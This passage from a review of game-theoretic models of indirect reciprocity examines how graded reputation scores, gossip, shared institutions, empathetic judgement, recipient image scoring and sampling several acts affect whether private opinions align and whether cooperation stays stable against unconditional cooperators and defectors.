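Graded opinions can also be combined with all-or-nothing help. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023), each observer keeps a whole-number score from −R to R for everyone. An act judged good under the norm adds one point to the actor's score, and an act judged bad subtracts one. Scores of zero or more count as good and negative scores as bad, and people apply the leading eight to these labels as usual.

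The score acts as a buffer against mistakes. With R = 5, there are 11 grades. If Cleo gives Ben the top score and then misperceives one of his acts as bad, he drops from 5 to 4, and she still helps him. He would need six bad marks in a row to lose his good label. This slows the chain in which one mistaken opinion leads to a refusal, which leads to further bad opinions.

Schmid and colleagues proved that, after a single disagreement and with no further errors, scoring makes recovery at least as likely and at least as fast as with two grades. In simulations with seven grades, recovery time grew in proportion to population size under all eight norms. In a group of 50, recovery would take about 50 interactions under L1, L3, L4 and L7, and about 65 under the other four. With two grades, a group that size using Stern Judging takes about 175, if it recovers at all. In large groups, people typically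 agreed again before the disagreement had caused any refusals.

They then repeated Hilbe and colleagues' contests against ALLC and ALLD with 11 grades, leaving the other settings unchanged. When L1, L2 or L7 was the available norm, the population spent over 80% of the time with it. For L8, the figure was almost 70%. With two grades, the figures were 30% for L1, 89% for L2, 24% for L7 and 50% for L8. With 11 grades, helping stayed above 80% under L1, L2 and L7 even at an error rate of 10%.

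L3, L4, L5 and L6 still lost to ALLD. Scoring makes their users agree about one another, but defectors can earn good labels by refusing to help each other. Schmid and colleagues call such norms "gullible" and propose that, to succeed under private information, a norm must also never reward a bad person for refusing to help another bad person. Simple Standing therefore recovers well from errors but can't win back population share from defectors.

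Helping under L1, L2, L7 and L8 peaked at an intermediate number of grades, because a long scale protects good reputations but also makes mistaken opinions slower to correct, including good opinions of defectors. L2's share of the time fell from 89% with two grades to 46% with three. On the scale from −5 to 5, moving the threshold anywhere between −2 and 4 made no significant difference. Thresholds near the bottom of the scale did more harm than those near the top. Neither L7 nor L8 recovers if everybody begins with a negative score.

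These results concern how often a norm prevails in a small population, and finer grades don't make any of the eight norms an ESS. With 11 grades, residents almost always consider one another good, so they behave like ALLC players, and the norm and ALLC replace each other about as often as chance would predict. That is still an improvement for Simple Standing, which ALLC replaced nearly five times as often as chance would predict with two grades. Everyone in the model uses the same scale and threshold, so the model doesn't test mutants that use a shorter scale or demand a higher score. When only one person sees each act, finer grades can't produce an ESS either, because Murase and Hilbe's result for independent opinions extends to graded reputations.

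### Gradual judgements in an experiment

Yamamoto, Okada and Suzuki (2025), in *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity*, asked people to judge a donor whose reputation they already knew. They collected 1,850 responses through a Japanese crowdsourcing site in November 2024. Each participant read one of 18 versions of a story set in a restaurant, in which Bob asks his colleague Alice to take over his night shift. Alice agrees or refuses, and each of them has a good reputation, a bad one or none. Participants then used five-point scales to rate how reliable, likeable and approachable Alice was.

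The researchers grouped the 18 sets of ratings into good, neutral and bad. A simple pattern emerged:

| Donor's earlier reputation | After helping anyone | After refusing a good or neutral recipient | After refusing a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | good | neutral | good |
| Neutral | good | bad | neutral |
| Bad | neutral | bad | bad |

Helping raises a donor's reputation by one grade. Refusing lowers it by one grade, unless the recipient is bad, in which case it stays the same. A donor already at the top or bottom of the scale can't move past it. Yamamoto and colleagues call this rule "gradating" and compare it to L1. The rule has both properties favoured in the models: a good donor can help a bad recipient without losing reputation, and a bad donor gains nothing by refusing a bad recipient.

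The experiment is weaker evidence about how opinions change over time. Each participant gave one overall rating after reading both Alice's history and her latest act, and averaging the two could produce much the same pattern. The stories also told participants what the other colleagues thought of Alice and Bob, so reputations were public. The researchers caution that the norm may partly reflect Japanese culture.

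Yamamoto and colleagues then built an evolutionary model in which everyone judges by the gradating rule and reputations are public. People differ only in which of the three grades they help, which gives eight action rules, including ALLC and ALLD. Without errors, the tolerant rule of helping good and neutral people leads to full cooperation but isn't an ESS, because ALLC earns as much.

The researchers classify only one of the eight rules as an ESS. People who follow it help neutral people but refuse both good and bad ones, and they help a third of the time. The rule ties with a mutant who helps only good people, but it qualifies under a common definition that allows a tie if the resident strategy does better once the mutant is common. Under the strict definition used for the other norms here, none of the eight rules is an ESS.

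The outcome changes when some intended help fails and newcomers keep arriving with random action rules. At b = 3 and c = 1, with the failure and arrival rates both at 2%, ALLD spreads first and then gives way to the odd rule. Newcomers who help only good people accumulate alongside the odd rule and take over, and the tolerant rule then replaces them, raising helping to nearly 100%. If 5% of intended help fails and newcomers arrive at a rate of 1%, the population stays with the odd rule and helps about a third of the time. With both rates at 3%, the tolerant rule becomes the majority rule from each of eight starting populations that used a single action rule.

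High cooperation in this model therefore depends on a steady supply of newcomers, including ALLD players, who keep ALLC rare by exploiting it. The model has no mutants who judge differently and no assessment errors, so it doesn't test whether the gradating rule can survive among people who disagree about one another.

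## What brings private opinions into line

Under the norms examined so far, people form opinions only from what they see for themselves. Outside the models, people also gossip, consult records and notice how others treat someone. Any of these could make conditional helping stable by raising h_G − h_B, the correlation between two people's opinions of a third. In the invasion test with b = 3, c = 1 and μ = 0.02, Stern Judging, which collapses without these other sources of information, resists ALLC and ALLD once the correlation exceeds about 0.18. For Simple Standing, the threshold is about 0.64.

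The source of agreement must also survive. People might do better by ignoring it, by avoiding its costs or by feeding it false information.

### How gossip creates agreement

*A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation* (Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2023) starts from independent opinions, the least favourable case. People then gossip for T rounds. In each round, everyone asks a random member of the population about Ben, for example, and adopts that person's opinion. People then observe one another again, and the cycle repeats until reputations settle.

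After one round, Ana and Cleo can disagree about Ben only if they asked different people, which has a probability of 1 − 1/N, and if those two people disagreed. T rounds therefore multiply the chance of disagreement by (1 − 1/N)^T, which is close to e^(−τ), where τ = T/N is the *gossip duration*. Accurate gossip leaves the average share of good opinions unchanged. Before it starts, Cleo considers Ben good and Ana considers him bad with probability h(1 − h). Afterwards this probability is h(1 − h)e^(−τ), and by the definition of h_G it is also h(1 − h_G). Setting the two equal gives

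1 − h_G = (1 − h)e^(−τ)

The correlation h_G − h_B then works out as 1 − e^(−τ), whatever the norm.

In the running example, the invasion test requires an h_G above 0.674 for Stern Judging. At that level of agreement, residents consider 60.2% of people good. So e^(−τ) = 0.326/0.398 = 0.82, and the threshold for τ is 0.197, or about 0.20. Kawakatsu and colleagues derive the general formula, which without implementation errors is

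τ > ln{[2 − b/(b − c/(2 − 2μ))] · b/(b − c/(1 − 2μ))}

The benefit must also exceed c/(1 − 2μ), as it must when everyone shares one opinion.

Stern Judging becomes stable with much less gossip than it needs for nearly full cooperation. Just above the stability threshold, Stern Judging residents help each other only 60% of the time. This rises to 72% at τ = 0.4 and 94% at τ = 1, and approaches 98% with unlimited gossip.

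Combining the same relation with the invasion test for Simple Standing gives a different pattern (μ = 0.02):

| b/c | Gossip duration needed under Stern Judging | Gossip duration needed under Simple Standing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 1.54 |

A larger benefit from helping makes it easier for Stern Judging to keep out ALLD but harder for Simple Standing to keep out ALLC. Simple Standing therefore needs less gossip when helping is barely worthwhile and several times as much when it is very valuable.

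Universal defection also remains stable. At b/c = 5 and τ = 0.4, with both error rates at 2%, Kawakatsu and colleagues found that Stern Judging populations ended up either all discriminators or all defectors, depending on the initial mix. Simulations of 100 people gave the same result.

### Large groups and common sources

Since τ = T/N, a larger group needs more rounds to reach the same τ. For τ = 0.2, a group of 100 needs 20 rounds between one set of observations and the next, and a group of 1,000 needs 200. In each round, everyone asks about everyone else. In an infinite population, no finite number of rounds has any effect, because two people's opinions almost never come from the same observer.

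A common source avoids this problem. In the second version of the model, one randomly chosen person serves as the source in each period, and each person consults the source about Ben with probability Q. Ana and Cleo both consult the source with probability Q², in which case they are sure to agree. Otherwise their opinions are independent. The correlation is therefore Q², and Kawakatsu and colleagues show that the two versions are equivalent when τ = −ln(1 − Q²). At b/c = 3, Stern Judging requires each person to consult the source about 42% of the time, however large the group is.

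In 2021, Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin modelled a public institution that monitors behaviour and broadcasts reputations. If everyone relies on it for every opinion, Q = 1 and assessment is public. But the calculation for a single source suggests that Stern Judging can be stable once people consult the institution for 42% of their opinions, although at that threshold they help each other only 60% of the time.

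### Whether people would keep listening

The gossip model gives everyone the same habit of listening, so its stability condition doesn't cover a mutant who stops. The payoff is easy to work out, though. Under Stern Judging, someone who judges only from their own observations holds opinions unrelated to anyone else's. Half of the people they meet look bad to them, and half of the observers disapprove of whatever they do. At τ = 0.4 and b = 3, the comparison is as follows:

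| Strategy among gossiping Stern Judging residents | Helps | Receives help | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident | 72% | 72% | 1.44 |
| ALLC | 100% | 71% | 1.14 |
| Discriminator who doesn't listen | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| ALLD | 0% | 29% | 0.86 |

Listening therefore benefits the listener, and relying on an institution likewise benefits the individual who does so. If everyone else relies on the institution completely, residents earn 1.96 and a Stern Judging user who ignores it earns 1.00.

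Selection can preserve a shared source under Stern Judging, but getting one started is much harder because the first users gain no advantage. Where nobody gossips, Stern Judging users' opinions are random, equally likely to be good or bad. A lone listener only collects these random opinions and earns 1.00, the same as everyone else, while an ALLD mutant earns 1.50. Being the only one to consult an institution is equally useless, since a donor gains from knowing a recipient's official reputation only if onlookers know it too.

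The comparison changes when information is costly, because ALLC and ALLD players can skip both observation and gossip. At τ = 0.4, residents can each spend up to about 0.3 per game on information before ALLC players do equally well. With fully shared opinions, the limit falls to 0.08 because almost everyone is then good, so discriminators rarely have a reason to behave differently from ALLC players. This limit is roughly (b + c)μ under Stern Judging and cμ under Simple Standing, where it equals 0.02 in the example. As errors become rarer, even a tiny cost is enough to let ALLC invade.

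People must spread information as well as listen to it, and the table shows no reason for anyone to spread it. *Explaining the evolution of gossip* addresses this with a simulated population in which gossip evolves. Because gossipers spread reputations, others have a reason to cooperate with them, and this help lets gossipers multiply. Stanford CDDRL's *Simulating Gossip as a Means of Conveying Information and Boosting Cooperation*, a summary of such a model, notes that the simulated individuals tend to abandon three strategies: always cooperating, always defecting, and cooperating only with people who don't gossip. Gossipers therefore gain a benefit that the consensus model lacks, but they gain it because people are wary of anyone who might talk about them, whether or not two observers agree.

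### Mistakes and lies

People can also make mistakes when they copy an opinion. Kawakatsu and colleagues model this with a small chance that someone who hears "good" records "bad", and another for the reverse. These mistakes build up over the rounds. If each chance is 1% in a group of 100, 20 rounds move the average opinion a third of the way towards one half. Under Stern Judging, the group then has to gossip for longer, and even unlimited gossip no longer does as well as public assessment. The minimum benefit also rises as the mistakes become more common.

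Biased mistakes in gossip can do less harm than balanced ones, and sometimes they help. When gossip turns bad reports into good ones more often than the reverse, people converge on favourable opinions, and Stern Judging needs less gossip. When mistakes are frequent, a slight bias towards bad reports makes matters worse, but a strong one helps because people then largely agree about who is bad, and Stern Judging counts refusing to help a bad person as good behaviour. Simple Standing and Shunning, however, need more gossip to resist ALLD as the gossip becomes more negative.

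These results don't cover liars with something to gain, because everyone in the model distorts reports to the same degree and regardless of who benefits. A real liar could protect friends and discredit rivals. Kawakatsu and colleagues point to earlier models in which dishonest gossipers outcompete honest ones under some conditions, usually reducing cooperation. Stanford University (2024) likewise reports that in simulations by Michele Gelfand's team, cooperation thrived only when gossip was accurate. *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation* argues that gossip can explain cooperation only if it carries real information, so a theory must also explain why people tell the truth. It suggests two possible explanations, cross-checking of reports and social bonds between the people who exchange them. According to *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is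 pro-socially motivated*, whether gossip promotes cooperation depends on the gossiper's motive.

In the peer version of the gossip model, people replace their opinion with the latest one they hear, so the model doesn't capture cross-checking well. Someone who asked several people and compared their answers would be harder to fool. Kawakatsu and colleagues leave open how several conflicting sources would affect agreement.

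### Judging from the donor's point of view

Cleo could also avoid unfair verdicts without changing her opinion of Ben. If Ana refuses to help Ben because she considers him bad, Cleo can judge the refusal by Ana's opinion of Ben instead of her own. Radzvilavicius, Stewart and Plotkin proposed this *empathetic* judgement in 2019. Under Stern Judging, it prevents unfair verdicts on discriminators who act on their honest opinions.

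Kawakatsu and colleagues show that if observers judge empathetically with probability Q², reputations follow the same equations as with a single source of gossip. In the running example, observers who take the donor's view 18% of the time can therefore keep out ALLC and ALLD. Kawakatsu and colleagues cite the 2019 study's finding that empathy can evolve under the right conditions, and infer that consulting a single source can evolve under the same ones.

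That inference seems too quick, because the equivalence concerns mutants who act without regard to their opinions. Suppose everyone else is fully empathetic. A mutant who considers nearly everyone bad refuses nearly everyone, and observers excuse each refusal because the mutant does consider the recipient bad. At b = 3 and c = 1, this mutant earns 2.92 and the residents earn 1.96. ALLD players, however, form opinions like everybody else in the model, so they refuse many people they consider good, and empathetic observers judge them bad for it.

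Less empathy doesn't solve the problem. Empathy changes how people judge Ana but, unlike gossip, leaves their opinions of Ben independent. The help a mutant receives therefore changes linearly with how often the mutant considers others good, much as it did with how often a mutant helps under solitary observation. A mutant at one extreme or the other nearly always beats the residents. At b/c = 3, mutants who consider nearly everyone bad can invade if observers are empathetic less than 41% or more than 59% of the time. Between those levels, mutants who consider nearly everyone good can invade, although they earn only slightly more than the residents (1.76 against 1.75 at 50%). Even a mutant who merely stops being empathetic earns 2.44 among fully empathetic residents, whereas one who ignores a source that everyone else consults earns only 1.00.

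This is also difficult in practice because Cleo has to know what Ana thinks of Ben. Once Ana has refused to help Ben, she has every reason to say she thought he was bad, even if she didn't.

### Judging people by how others treat them

If Ana is a discriminator, her behaviour towards Ben reveals what she thinks of him. Observers use this information in a 2026 model by Yukari Jessica Tham and colleagues, updating their opinions of both the donor and the recipient after each act. Under the most effective rule for recipients, *recipient image scoring*, observers consider people who receive help good and people who are denied it bad.

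The idea had precedents. In their 2023 paper, Murase and Hilbe let an act change both the donor's and the recipient's reputations, mainly with public information, and *The Other Side of the Coin* (2024) examined norms for recipients. The newer model adds a way for private opinions to align without anyone exchanging them.

A calculation with the goodness maps shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that everyone watches every act, judges donors by Stern Judging and recipients by recipient image scoring, and makes mistakes in 2% of each kind of judgement. Opinions about Ben may be evenly split before he meets Ana. Once she helps him, 98% of observers consider him good, and if she refuses, 98% consider him bad. The split does pass to Ana, as it always does under Stern Judging, but it ends the next time that she is a recipient herself. The results are:

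| Norm | How often residents help | h_G | Resident payoff at b = 3, c = 1 | ALLC | ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging alone | 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Stern Judging with recipient image scoring | 89% | 0.96 | 1.79 | 1.59 | 0.41 |

With the second rule added, Stern Judging resists both mutants whenever b/c exceeds about 1.18, with no upper limit. Judging recipients also benefits the individual judge. A mutant who uses Stern Judging for donors but ignores how people treat recipients drifts back to opinions as random as a coin toss and earns 1.00.

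Recipient image scoring increases the agreement that comes from watching the same act, so it needs more than one observer per act. If only one person sees each act, that observer adopts Ana's view of Ben, while other observers adopt the views of other donors. In a large population, their opinions remain independent, so Murase and Hilbe's theorem still rules out a stable norm.

Tham's team also ran a much wider search, using the supercomputer Fugaku to test over a million combinations of norms. According to Kobe University, 61 were both highly cooperative and evolutionarily stable. All 61 update the recipient's reputation in some form, which is good evidence that judging donors alone leaves out something useful and that recipient image scoring isn't an isolated exception. It doesn't show that updating recipients is sufficient, since nearly all the combinations failed. Which combinations pass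 also depends on the mutants, error rates and benefit used in the test.

Tham points out that people who treat someone badly because others do so may end up excluding or bullying that person. In the calculation above, if Ana refuses Ben by mistake, nearly everyone comes to consider him bad, so the next donor probably refuses him too, which reinforces his bad reputation. He can restore his reputation only by helping someone when he is the donor. People with few chances to help others, for example because they are poor or ill, might never restore theirs. Tham adds that experiments are needed to test whether people really form reputations this way.

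### Look twice, forgive once

Observers could also look at more of a person's behaviour before they decide. Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2024), in *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes*, let each observer sample M of a donor's acts at random and judge each one by the usual norm. The observer considers the donor good if at least a share q of the M acts pass. If a single act passes with probability p, the donor gets a good reputation with probability

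Σ (M choose m) · p^m · (1 − p)^(M−m), summed over every whole number m from qM (rounded up) to M

The policy that does best in most of the comparisons, called "look twice, forgive once", uses M = 2 and q = ½, so one good act out of two is enough for a good reputation. The formula then reduces to 1 − (1 − p)². Requiring both acts to pass gives p², which does worse than looking once, because the second look mainly adds another chance to see an isolated slip.

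Under Stern Judging, the tolerant policy makes nearly all opinions good even if they start out random. When half of all opinions are good, a random act passes half the time, so a donor judged on two acts gets a good reputation 75% of the time. As good opinions become more common, donors and observers more often agree that a recipient is good, so more acts pass. If people repeatedly renew all their opinions at the same time, with μ = 0.02, the share of good opinions rises from 50% to 75%, 86% and 93%, and settles at 99.96%. With b/c = 5 and error rates of 2%, Michel-Mata and colleagues found cooperation above 99.8% under both Image Scoring and Stern Judging, and discriminators resisted ALLC and ALLD in both cases.

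Under this policy, two observers nearly always agree because both consider nearly everyone good, an outcome Michel-Mata and colleagues describe as emergent agreement. Each observer still samples different acts, so the correlation between opinions is zero in a population of identical discriminators. The policy therefore shouldn't be stable by the invasion test.

Discriminators pass the test against ALLC and ALLD because pooling makes payoff a nonlinear function of how often a player helps. When observers forgive one refusal out of two, occasional refusals do little harm to a player's reputation, while frequent ones do a lot. The best reply can then be to help only some of the time, but discriminating is not the best way to do so. At b = 3 and μ = 0.02 under Stern Judging, residents earn 2.00, less than 0.001 more than ALLC, while a mutant who ignores reputations and helps a random 84% of the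 time earns 2.07.

Michel-Mata and colleagues report that such random helpers can invade a population in which everyone uses the same pooling rule, but that a mixture of tolerant and strict discriminators can resist them. This is consistent with Murase and Hilbe's theorem, which does not rule out stable mixtures.

The pooling rule can itself evolve. When q was fixed and people could choose any M, the population usually settled on two looks, even though looking more often carried no penalty. Observers who look more often recognise discriminators more accurately and so help them more. Observers who look less often refuse to help a few discriminators, but they aren't penalised because the more careful observers forgive them. Looking more often was an advantage only when errors were very common or the benefit of help was very large. When M and q both varied, within a smaller set of strategies,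 "look twice, forgive once" typically coexisted with stricter people who looked at more acts. Without it, the stricter strategies couldn't survive against ALLC and ALLD.

As with gossip, tolerant discrimination is hard to establish. Under Stern Judging, a rare tolerant discriminator can't invade a population of defectors, because it still considers many of them good. Once established, the policy can succeed even when people use different norms. When Michel-Mata and colleagues permanently divided the population between Image Scoring and Stern Judging, discriminators could still take over from a wide range of starting points. Both norms judge behavior toward good people in the same way, and under a tolerant policy most people are considered good.

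### Smaller groups inside larger ones

These mechanisms are all modelled in a single group where anyone may watch, question or imitate anyone else. In real societies, people gossip mostly within families, workplaces and neighbourhoods, so gossip can align opinions within each group while leaving differences between groups.

Suppose a population consists of equal-sized groups. Members of a group share the same opinion of each person, different groups form their opinions independently, and people meet at random across the whole population. Two random people are certain to agree only if they belong to the same group, so the correlation is one divided by the number of groups. At b/c = 3 and μ = 0.02, Stern Judging resists invasion by ALLC and ALLD with up to five groups, but ALLD can invade with six. Helping falls from 98% with one group to 87.5% with two and 62% with five.

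So opinions can be quite fragmented and still support some cooperation, as long as all groups apply the same norm and each judges people without favouring its own members. Either condition could fail. Kawakatsu and colleagues suggest studying people who spread kind gossip about their own group and unkind gossip about others, and ask when separate gossip networks would split a population into camps.

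Schnell and Muthukrishna (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity undermines indirect reciprocity destabilizing large-scale cooperation*, raise a more basic objection, which is that a reputation earned in a small group can undermine cooperation in the larger group around it. An official who gives a public job to a cousin, for instance, helps the family and cheats everyone else. The family approves, and if its help is worth more to the official than the public's, the public's disapproval won't change what the official does.

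More information doesn't settle this kind of disagreement, because relatives and strangers may know exactly what the official did and why, and still each judge it correctly by their own group's interests. Gossip within the family would strengthen the incentive to favour relatives by making the family's rewards more reliable. A public institution would help only if people let its verdict override their family's when deciding whom to help. The gain from following a common source was large when everyone followed it, but it shrinks for someone who will receive help mainly from people who follow a different source.
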